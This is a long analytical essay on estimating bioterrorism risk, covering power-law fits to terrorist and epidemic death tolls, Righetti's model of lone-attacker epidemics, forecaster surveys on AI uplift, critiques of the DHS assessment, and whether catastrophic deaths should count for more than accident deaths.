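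Physical limits don't necessarily mean that the curve overstates the risk of very large attacks. With a contagious pathogen, going from 10,000 deaths to 10 million may be easier than reaching 10,000. Nineteen attacks, most of them small, are not enough evidence to tell whether the curve overstates or understates that risk.

### Terrorism by any weapon

There are far more data on terrorism in general. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to find out whether September 11 was a freak event or one that the rest of the record should have led people to expect. The next-largest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

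They removed September 11 from the data and fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people, of which there were fewer than a thousand. From each curve they calculated the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 people or more, the toll in New York, during those 40 years. They repeated this on 10,000 random resamplings of the data to allow for chance in which attacks occurred. Two versions of a power law gave chances of 30 and 35 percent. A stretched exponential, whose tail thins out faster, gave 19 percent. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, gave 11 percent. The data were not enough to determine which of the three types was right, but under all of them an attack of that size was unsurprising.

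Mueller and Stewart claim that September 11 was an aberration, while Clauset and Woodard think it came from the same process as smaller attacks. The quiet years since 2001 fit both views, because an event with an 11 to 35 percent chance of happening in 40 years can easily happen once and not again for decades. The researchers disagree over whether the attack belongs in the calculation. If Clauset and Woodard are right, an average that leaves it out is too low.

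Their results give much less support to fears of biological attack. When they separated attacks by weapon, explosives had a 37 percent chance of producing a toll of that size over the 40 years, while chemical and biological weapons had a 2.3 percent chance, with a range from zero to 8.5. They explain that such attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. If there were one attack a year on the curve that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, the same chance would be 54 percent. With one deadly attack in 42 years, it would be 1.8 percent, close to the 2.3 percent estimate, which is another reason to prefer the lower rate.

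The curve for all terrorism also falls much more steeply, with an exponent of about 1.4. If we extend it far beyond the data, as the others did with theirs, an attack that kills more than a million people would happen about once every 430,000 years and add about eight expected deaths a year worldwide. We probably can't learn much about engineered diseases from that calculation, because nearly all the attacks behind it involved bombs and guns. But the same kind of reasoning produced the estimate of 141,000, which is more than 10,000 times higher.

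Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021, which depended heavily on the total number of attacks. With 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, the chance was 4 to 12 percent. With 2,000 it was 19 to 46 percent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 percent. The method assumes that attacks are independent draws from a process that does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some of the responses published alongside the study questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard agree that it is not believable over very long periods. They add that security measures have already affected the data, so their figures describe the danger with those measures in place.

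### Epidemics

Natural epidemics are a better guide to how many people a contagious disease can kill, though not to how often someone might release one. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It stops at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how later epidemics ended. It measures each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

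The intensities followed a power law at the upper end, with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense was only about five times as rare. The number of epidemics was much less stable and varied ninefold over the period, so the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu ranged from 0.27 to 1.9 percent. Marani and colleagues would expect one that severe every 91 years at the outbreak rate around 1918, and about every 400 years (range 332 to 489) at the rate for 2000 to 2019.

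In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated the average wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity at under 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. Such a pandemic would be nearly a hundred times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most extreme event in their data. The 400-year figure is much more trustworthy because it concerns an event that has happened.

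*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. By the estimates in its table, the Black Death caused nearly 40 percent of all the deaths, and the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS together caused about four-fifths.

Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent of about 0.6. Any exponent below 1 gives an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than exist. They therefore capped the toll at the world's population, then 7.7 billion, and calculated an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic. In their view, the historical average of 4.9 million is too low because the past contains too few of the largest events. They conclude that nobody should compare deaths from contagious diseases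 with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fitted them at least as well. Simulated log-normal data looked just like the real data on both of the main tests that Cirillo and Taleb used. The record also has many gaps, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485. Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for gaps by recalculating their results with a few epidemics left out at random, but Corral points out that this cannot correct for the absence of unknown epidemics.

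This is a serious objection to the claim that epidemics follow a power law, but it gives little reason to trust the historical average. Corral's fitted log-normal curve, capped at the world's population, gives an average of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, almost three times the historical figure. Under both the log-normal and the power law, a few huge epidemics account for most of the deaths.

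| Data | Exponent | How much rarer is an event ten times as large? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deadly terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | 1.4 | 25 times | Clauset and Woodard |
| Epidemic intensity, 1600–1945 | 0.71 | 5 times | Marani and colleagues |
| Epidemic deaths since 429 BC | 0.6 | 4 times | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Chemical and biological attacks, killed and injured | 0.5 | 3 times | Clauset and colleagues |

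*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) applies the argument to a comparison made during the Covid-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and co-authors had calculated that, in most of the hard-hit places they studied, a person under 65 faced a daily risk of dying from Covid-19 similar to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues dispute the figure, but say it would mislead even if it were right for one person. They argue that if a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the disease, because car crashes are not contagious. They also show that averages become reliable very slowly when tails are heavy. For a power law with an exponent of about 1.13, it takes around 100 trillion observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

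Cirillo and Taleb's argument rules out comparing two historical averages as if they were equally reliable, but other comparisons are still possible. For example, their figure of 7 million deaths per epidemic could be multiplied by the yearly frequency of epidemics and compared with annual road deaths, as long as the uncertainty is stated.

### Tornadoes and selection bias

Mueller and Stewart accept that terrorism deaths are unevenly spread, but they reject the columnist Justin Fox's conclusion that even 50 years of data may not allow a confident prediction for the next year. They reply that tornado deaths in the United States can differ twentyfold from one year to another, and that this "lumpiness" does not stop anyone from analysing them.

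A ten-year average is a fairly good guide to deaths from bombings and shootings. Tornadoes killed 1,004 Americans between 2008 and 2017, and planners can use the ten-year average despite a twentyfold swing in deaths. The method works badly for contagious disease, where the largest epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's table killed about 1,800 times as many people as the median one. An emergency planner with ten years of records has probably seen something close to a bad year for tornadoes, but probably not for epidemics.

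Mueller and Stewart also accuse Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, which inspired Fox, of selection bias because it dwells on surprising events that turned out to matter and ignores those that came to nothing. That is a reasonable complaint about a book of examples, but it does not apply to Clauset and Woodard, who started from every deadly attack in their database. Mueller and Stewart add that such events owe their impact less to surprise than to the reaction, or overreaction, that follows. That may be true of September 11, but a million deaths in an epidemic would be an enormous loss however calmly governments responded.

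### When the danger itself changes

All these calculations assume that past and future attacks come from the same process, or at least that their sizes follow the same curve. Alexander doubted this because he thought September 11 had made terrorists more ambitious, security forces more watchful, or both. Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of epidemics is rising or falling. Taleb and colleagues argue that the historical gaps between pandemics are a poor guide to present risk because long-distance travel has grown. Marani and colleagues find that the expected wait for a 1918-scale epidemic is longer today than it was a century ago, but warn that it would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider plausible in the coming decades.

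Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, makes the most direct case that the record of bioterrorism will stop being a guide. Kaufman works on detecting engineered pandemics early. He concedes at the start that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, and that he is predicting a future in which one could kill everyone. His argument has four premises:

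1. The knowledge, talent, motivation and resources needed to cause a catastrophic pandemic keep falling, because biological tools are improving, more people have the training, and AI systems could guide those who lack it.
2. A small number of people believe that the world would be better without humans, for example because they care above all about animals, ecosystems or the prevention of suffering.
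3. Some of those people are capable, careful and willing to work in secret for years.
4. They would have no interest in a small attack, since it would cause suffering without bringing about what they want.

Kaufman concludes that as the barriers fall, the chance that such a person succeeds becomes dangerously high. People with these aims would not have shown up in the record earlier, because until recently they could not do anything they would have considered worth doing.

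There is some evidence that groups have wanted to destroy all or most of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name three: Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, R.I.S.E. wanted to destroy most of humanity to protect nature, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued publicly for extinction. All three lacked the means. It is unclear how many capable people hold such views. Kaufman calls the belief uncommon but "not that rare" and suspects it is more common among engineering-minded people, but gives no figures for either claim.

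Aum's history fits less well with the idea that such people would ignore small attacks. When its biological attacks failed, the cult turned to sarin. It left a trail of failures and smaller attacks, and other groups that need practice might do the same. Kaufman means a patient individual with a single aim, who may behave differently, but no known case shows this.

The claim that barriers are falling matters most, because Aum and the others already had the motive. But Kaufman's argument also depends on defences failing to keep pace. He lists several that could improve over the same period, including checks on customers who order biological services, early detection, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. If these keep pace, more people could gain the ability to start an epidemic without any increase in the chance that one kills millions. An attack that killed a million people would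 already be far outside the record, and killing everyone would be much harder.

A made-up example shows why counting attacks could be slow to settle the question. Suppose that in any year, one in every 100 million people with the necessary skills would attempt a catastrophic attack and succeed. With 10,000 such people in the world, the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and 75 years without such an attack are 99 percent likely. If a million people acquire the skills, the chance rises to 1 percent a year. Another 25 quiet years would still be 78 percent likely, even though the danger had grown a hundredfold. Arrests, failed attempts and tests of what people without specialist training can do would give an earlier sign of whether Kaufman is right.

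## How is the toll of an attack that has never happened estimated?

No terrorist has ever started an epidemic that killed thousands of people, so analysts cannot estimate the likely toll by averaging past cases. They can instead extend a power law from small attacks to larger ones, break an imagined attack into steps and estimate each one, or ask experts and skilled forecasters how likely the whole event is. The last two methods rely heavily on judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that specialists in cyberattacks can check their judgements against decades of incident records, while a panel on biological attack has to reason about events that have not occurred.

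### A chain of six estimates

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, used the step-by-step method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He wanted to convert the results of safety tests on AI systems into numbers of deaths, so he first needed an estimate of the risk today.

His estimate covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are caused by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. None of the attacks on Leitenberg's list would qualify. The total risk from bioterrorism would be higher, because it also includes larger groups and state programmes.

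Righetti multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths a year = people × share able × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people, because a trained virologist is much more likely to succeed than someone without a science degree.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
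| People worldwide with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Number able to do so without anyone stopping them | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0066 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

The last row adds up to about 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. Righetti gives each attack a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic and assumes such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

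He considers the evidence strongest for the number of people, which he scaled up from American degree records, and for the death toll, which he took from natural epidemics. Even so, leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average toll implied by most of the sources he compared from between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The share of people who would try is much harder to estimate. When Righetti multiplied the number of people with extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent, he got estimates as low as 0.00002 per million people a year. Some of the experts and forecasters he surveyed gave estimates as high as 100 per million, five million times as many, though he suspects that some of them misread the question. He treated these figures as outer limits and relied more on a comparison with attempts to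 assassinate American presidents, which he put at 32 per 400 million people-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year. That rate would mean about 27 attempts a year in a country of 340 million, far more than the public record shows, so there seems to be a mistake in the units. Any error in the share changes expected deaths in proportion, so if only a tenth as many people would try, expected deaths fall to a tenth.

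Public records can also miss people who intended an attack. Righetti found about eight publicly known cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him they felt strongly that more than ten people a year had such plans.

### Why the headline figure is too low

Multiplying Righetti's best guesses gives a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an epidemic and 5,000 expected deaths a year, but he reports 0.15 percent and 2,000. Even with his 0.15 percent, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would give 3,750 expected deaths a year.

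The mismatch arises because Righetti's figure of 2,000 is a median. He gave each of the six factors a range as well as a best guess. A computer picked a random value from each range, multiplied the six values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Half of the results were above 2,000 and half below. Righetti's chart captions confirm that the figure is a median, although he calls it "expected deaths" in the text.

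Expected deaths are a mean, so a few very high possible values raise them above the median. Suppose an analyst thinks that a danger is equally likely to kill an average of 100, 2,000 or 40,000 people a year. The median is 2,000, but the mean is about 14,000. The lowest value does little to offset the highest because a toll can't be less than zero.

Righetti mostly used log-normal curves, for which there is a simple conversion:

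mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the result. Righetti gives a 90 percent range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, which spans 3.29 standard deviations on a bell curve. So σ is ln(35,000/146) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.67, and the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 expected deaths a year instead of 2,000.

The figure of 3,750 combines a median probability with a death toll that is close to a mean, so it is neither the median nor the mean. Righetti gives a 90 percent range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic. On a log-normal curve with that range, the median toll is one million deaths and the mean is about 2.7 million.

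A government that wants to compare expected deaths should use the mean. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), a review of the US government's bioterrorism assessment, proves a similar point. When analysts are unsure of a probability, they can replace the range of possible values with its mean and still get the right overall chance of each death toll, but using the median would give the wrong answer.

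The mean has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on the values Righetti knows least about. About half of the 8,000 comes from the 5% of runs that produced more than 35,000 deaths a year, in which several uncertain factors all happened to be high. If he had chosen slightly narrower ranges for those factors, the mean would have fallen a good deal but the median would hardly have changed.

### The right accident figure to compare

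Righetti counts possible attackers and victims worldwide, so his result is not directly comparable with the 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If Americans died in proportion, his median would imply about 80 American deaths a year and his mean about 330, slightly fewer than drown in bathtubs by Mueller and Stewart's count. Even the top of his range, 35,000 deaths worldwide, would imply about 1,500 American deaths a year, compared with about 4,000 from drowning and 184,265 from all accidents.

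Righetti concludes that today's risk from lone attackers is "much below other public health priorities". Correcting the average makes the risk four times as large but does not change that conclusion. The conclusion could change if the estimate assumed that a much larger share of people would try an attack, or if it included organised groups and states, which he left out.

As with the hypothetical cause B, these are averages, and almost every actual year would have no such deaths.

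### What if AI makes attacks easier?

Righetti then imagined that AI systems had passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, a panel of judges rated the attack plans that graduates produced with AI's help as satisfactory. He assumed that nobody had added new safeguards.

In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. (The 89,000 is again a median, so it is lower than the total in the table.) The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold to about 1 percent, and the median toll rises from 2,000 to 14,000, with a range of about 1,200 to 305,000. Converted in the same way, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year worldwide, or some 2,400 in the United States if Americans die in proportion to their share of the world's population.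 In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous pathogens, and the median toll reaches 52,000.

Because the factors multiply, raising two of them together increases the estimated toll far more than raising either alone. When Righetti raised only the success rate of science graduates, to 10 percent, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only the share of them who would try, to one per million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it passed 100,000. The two could easily rise together, because more people might think an attack worth attempting if it became easier. Righetti allowed for this by doubling the share of science graduates who would try.

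He also asked six experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to review his work and give their own estimates. Their median estimates for today's risk were 0.1 percent a year and 2,000 deaths, with a range of 100 to 68,000 deaths. For the scenario with more capable AI, their medians were 0.6 percent and 8,000 deaths, with a range of 550 to 250,000 deaths. The experts alone gave medians of 5,000 deaths today and 7,000 in the AI scenario, a much smaller rise than Righetti estimated.

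The close agreement between medians is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read his draft and estimates before giving their own. It also hides large differences between individual reviewers. In several cases, one reviewer's 90 percent range for a factor did not overlap with another's.

### Asking for the probability directly

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants, who had not seen Righetti's numbers, estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

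The median expert put it at 0.3 percent. If AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the figure rose to 1.5 percent. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, it was 1.25 percent. That fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked misuse of their systems and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

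A 0.3 percent annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year worldwide, and a 1.5 percent chance means at least 1,500. The true averages would be higher, because many such epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people. If each killed 2.5 million, Righetti's figure, the averages would be 7,500 and 37,500 deaths a year.

According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, the generalist forecasters gave similar results to the experts. Superforecasters and specialists agreed less in a 2022 tournament, where they debated catastrophic risks and revised their estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on that tournament, describes the tournament's figures for biological catastrophe as probably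 the best available, but notes that the two groups still disagreed substantially after the debate.

The participants in the 2025 survey were poor at forecasting AI progress. Most thought AI would not match the leading virologists on the problem-solving test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The Institute thinks AI had probably also passed another of the survey's milestones, a set of long written questions about biological threats.

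A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 77 forecasters predicted the results.

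| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share who completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

AI did better than expected on a written test of expertise but then helped beginners less than expected in the laboratory. Newer models may already help more than the trial found, but in the trial a high test score did not translate into laboratory success for people without training. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, although the groups were small.

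Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so the estimates are not for bioterrorism alone. The median was 0.3 percent. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median dropped to 0.2 percent.

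The later survey casts some doubt on the earlier figure of 1.5 percent. The median expert in 2025 gave that figure for the risk if AI matched the leading virologists. AI had done so before the later survey began, but the later forecasters still put the risk at 0.3 percent. The panels and questions differed, so this is not a clean test. It does suggest that people asked about a single hypothetical milestone may overstate how much they would change their minds once it arrived.

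| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance now | If AI becomes more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic by lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% |

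The four rows are not independent. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey, used its answers in his model, and chose his superforecasters from people who had done well in it. Bridget Williams worked on both surveys.

Even decades without such an epidemic would do little to show which forecast is right. Forecasters therefore have to earn trust on questions that can be answered soon, such as the outcome of the Active Site trial, in the hope that their skill carries over to questions about rare disasters.

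Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. With a world population of 6.7 billion, that is about 1.5 million expected deaths a year over 92 years, more than 700 times Righetti's headline figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the answers were highly subjective and that the survey did not adjust for who chose to respond.

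### The government's own assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security produced its first large bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages, from the terrorists' decision to attack, through the authorities' chances to stop them, to detection of the release. Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle, supplied a probability for every branch at every stage, and each path through the stages was a scenario. One agent had only 1,184 scenarios, while the agent with the most had nearly 193,000. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. The analysts multiplied each scenario's probability by its death toll and added up the results for each agent.

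This is Righetti's method with far more steps. The result was no more useful, because the department divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents and did not publish the total. A reader could see that one agent accounted for, say, a fifth of the risk, but not whether the whole risk was ten deaths a year or ten thousand, so nobody could compare it with road deaths. The National Academies committee pointed out that if better detectors and quarantine cut deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. It guessed that the analysts meant well and wanted to soften the stark numbers.

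The committee also found a mathematical error in the treatment of repeat attacks. Suppose terrorists who have succeeded once keep attacking until someone stops them, and each new attempt has a 90 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

In the committee's example, which assumed a 90 percent chance of success, the department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee objected, Battelle offered a new formula, which gave 91. The first figure was roughly ten times too low and the second roughly ten times too high. The assessment multiplied its death tolls by the formula's result. The errors are much smaller when the chance of success is low.

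The committee recommended publishing absolute numbers, merging stages and asking experts for single probabilities instead of whole distributions. Readers can check Righetti's model with a calculator, which reveals the gap between 2,000 and 3,750. But although the calculation is clear, one of its inputs, the share of people who would attempt an attack, is still largely a guess.

### Attackers who read the news

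The 2006 assessment treated each decision by a terrorist as a random event with a fixed probability. The committee objected that terrorists observe what the government does and respond to it. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the chance of terrorists choosing it in the model would not change.

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers can research their options before they decide, so they may act on different probabilities from those the defenders assigned. Defenders who allocate money using their own probabilities can therefore misallocate it.

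In a simple example, terrorists will make one attack. Experts think there is an 80 percent chance that they will use disease X, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20 percent chance that they will use disease Y, which would kill 400. Expected deaths are 880. The government then buys a vaccine that makes X harmless. If the probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 80, a reduction of 91 percent. But if the terrorists hear about the vaccine and switch to Y, expected deaths are 400, and the reduction is only 55 percent. Holding the probabilities fixed therefore overstates the vaccine's benefit in this case, but it can also understate the benefit if some terrorists would give up when they saw that X no longer worked.

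The committee wanted the department to keep making estimates, but to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who study American defences and try to achieve as much as possible of what they want. The analysis then produces the probability of each choice, so experts no longer have to guess it in advance. The committee acknowledged that this gives a conservative estimate, meaning one that is likely to be too high. Most plotters on record were nothing like such opponents. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological agents for years, and Mueller and Stewart found mainly amateurs among the people arrested for plots in the United States. Modelling a perfectly rational attacker is useful for finding weak points in a defence, but it moves the estimate towards the worst case, which makes it a poor comparison for a count of accident deaths.

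The objection is strongest when a government wants to know which disease or target to defend. Righetti does not try to predict either, and when an attack becomes easier, he adjusts the share of people who would try one. His model would still mislead someone who used it to judge a single safeguard, because attackers might get around that safeguard in a way he had not considered.

Righetti's review of the debate over whether such methods suit terrorism at all found that many researchers favour a compromise in which analysts keep their models simple, consult experts with a range of views, and discuss in words what the numbers leave out. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, go further and use almost no numbers. They treat risk as the product of attempt rate, success rate and severity, as Righetti in effect does, but judge only whether small wars are likely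 to raise each factor. They warn that "highly likely" in their paper describes confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. This approach avoids false precision, but a health minister could not use it to decide whether to worry more about bioterrorism or about falls.

### Borrowing from insurers

Every estimate so far starts from an attack that someone has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that for advanced AI the larger difficulty is disasters nobody has imagined yet. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with missing scenarios by adding an "other" category and giving it a probability. Carpenter and colleagues want to shrink that category by regularly writing new scenarios.

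They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise. The underwriters' standard model is

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of disasters in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them. It has the same two ingredients as expected deaths, frequency and size. Keeping the teams apart should mean that people who have spent weeks on a frightening story do not also decide how probable it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

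Under the American terrorism insurance programme, insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. A recent exercise described a radioactive bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate what the attack would cost them, but not how likely it was. For an engineered epidemic, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses. Underwriters have no claims history for such an event, so their probabilities would also have to come from judgement.

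Detailed scenarios create another problem, because an attack at one particular corner and hour is extremely unlikely even if an attack somewhere in the country within ten years is not. An underwriter therefore has to price the whole group of similar attacks that the scenario represents, and someone has to decide how large that group is. The Department of Homeland Security had the same difficulty with hundreds of thousands of scenarios instead of one, because each had a probability near zero.

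## Does a death in a catastrophe count for more than a death in an accident?

Suppose forecasters agreed that a biological attack had the same expected deaths as some everyday accident. For example, cause A, the accident, kills 100 people every year, while cause B, the attack, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. If a government could remove either one for the same price, would it have any reason to prefer removing B?

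### The case for equal weight

The argument that a death in a catastrophe counts no more than a death in an accident rests on two premises. The first is that a person's death is equally bad whether or not strangers die on the same day. The second is that when nobody knows who will die, or whether anyone will, a possible death should count in proportion to its probability. If both are true, 100 expected deaths from a catastrophe are exactly as bad as 100 from accidents.

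Using the value of a statistical life assumes this equality. A and B give a resident of the same country the same yearly chance of dying, so that resident would pay the same amount to eliminate either one.

But that resident is considering only their own survival. People also care what happens to everyone else and to their country, and most arguments for giving B more weight start from that concern.

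### Harm beyond the deaths

In a February 2017 Bloomberg View column, Justin Fox discussed an argument by Janan Ganesh of the *Financial Times*. "Bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without a threat to civil order," Ganesh wrote, but terrorism deaths could not. On this view, political violence attacks the rules and institutions that people rely on to live together. Damage to those institutions harms people the attackers never touched, so a terrorist killing does more harm than a fatal fall, even though both victims lose the same thing. Anderson points out that this argument depends on the consequences of terrorism, not its wickedness, so it can be included in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

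The figures partly support Ganesh. Fifty times the 431 bathtub drownings of 2011 would be about 21,500 deaths, fewer than Americans already accept on the roads. The risk of dying from terrorism was about 77 times as high in Northern Ireland as in the United States over roughly the same decades. The British government suspended Northern Ireland's parliament in 1972 and kept soldiers there for more than thirty years.

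Mueller and Stewart reply that terrorism has affected American society much less than people suppose. Before September 11, 88 percent of Americans told pollsters they were satisfied with their safety from physical harm or violence, and the share increased slightly afterwards. Cinema attendance rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002. But about a quarter of Americans say the attacks permanently changed how they live.

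They also argue that much of the cost comes from the reaction, which leaders can choose. After a bombing in Lebanon killed 241 American marines in 1983, President Reagan made a few speeches, eventually withdrew the troops and won re-election. They think the public might have accepted a milder response to September 11 too, and that no political pressure forced the invasion of Iraq.

Their own cost estimates help test both sides. They deliberately used high figures for indirect costs such as lost tourism. The last column shows each total divided by the number of deaths.

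| Event | Deaths | Value of lives lost | Total cost | Total cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | 2,975 | $25 billion | $250 billion | $84 million |
| London bombings, 2005 | 52 | $400 million | $5 billion | $96 million |
| Manchester bombing, 2017 | 23 | $175 million | $2.5 billion | $109 million |
| Orlando shooting, 2016 | 49 | $370 million | $425 million | $8.7 million |
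| US bathtub drownings, 2011 | 431 | $3.25 billion | $3.7 billion | $8.5 million |

A death in the London bombings cost about eleven times as much as a death in a bathtub, which supports Ganesh. But the Orlando attack killed almost as many people as the London bombings and cost about a twelfth as much. Terrorism therefore has no fixed extra cost per death, and the size of the reaction matters a great deal, as Mueller and Stewart say. Governments should still count the reaction, because if officials expect travellers to stay away after a bombing, the lost income is a real cost, however unreasonable the fear.

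The reply is weaker for an epidemic. A contagious disease fills hospitals and keeps people from working even if everyone stays calm. Avoiding crowds during an epidemic can also save lives, whereas hundreds of Americans died after September 11 because they drove instead of flying. Martin and Pindyck (2019) estimated in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption, partly because a pandemic could cause a severe economic contraction.

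So B probably does more harm than A at equal expected deaths. But the extra harm is lost income, fear and disorder, which an analyst can add without valuing any death more highly. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) recommends counting public fear separately in this way because fear may not grow in proportion to the number of people at risk.

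### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

Catastrophe aversion means giving more weight to deaths that occur together than to the same number occurring separately. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as preferring, between two risks with the same expected deaths, the one whose possible death tolls vary less. Someone with this preference would remove B before A even if B did no damage beyond the deaths.

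The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is a reason to worry about social collapse, so a government that had already counted the harm from collapse would count it twice if it also gave each death extra weight.

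Sometimes it is better for people to live or die together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person has a 25 percent chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they split up, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that everyone survives. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

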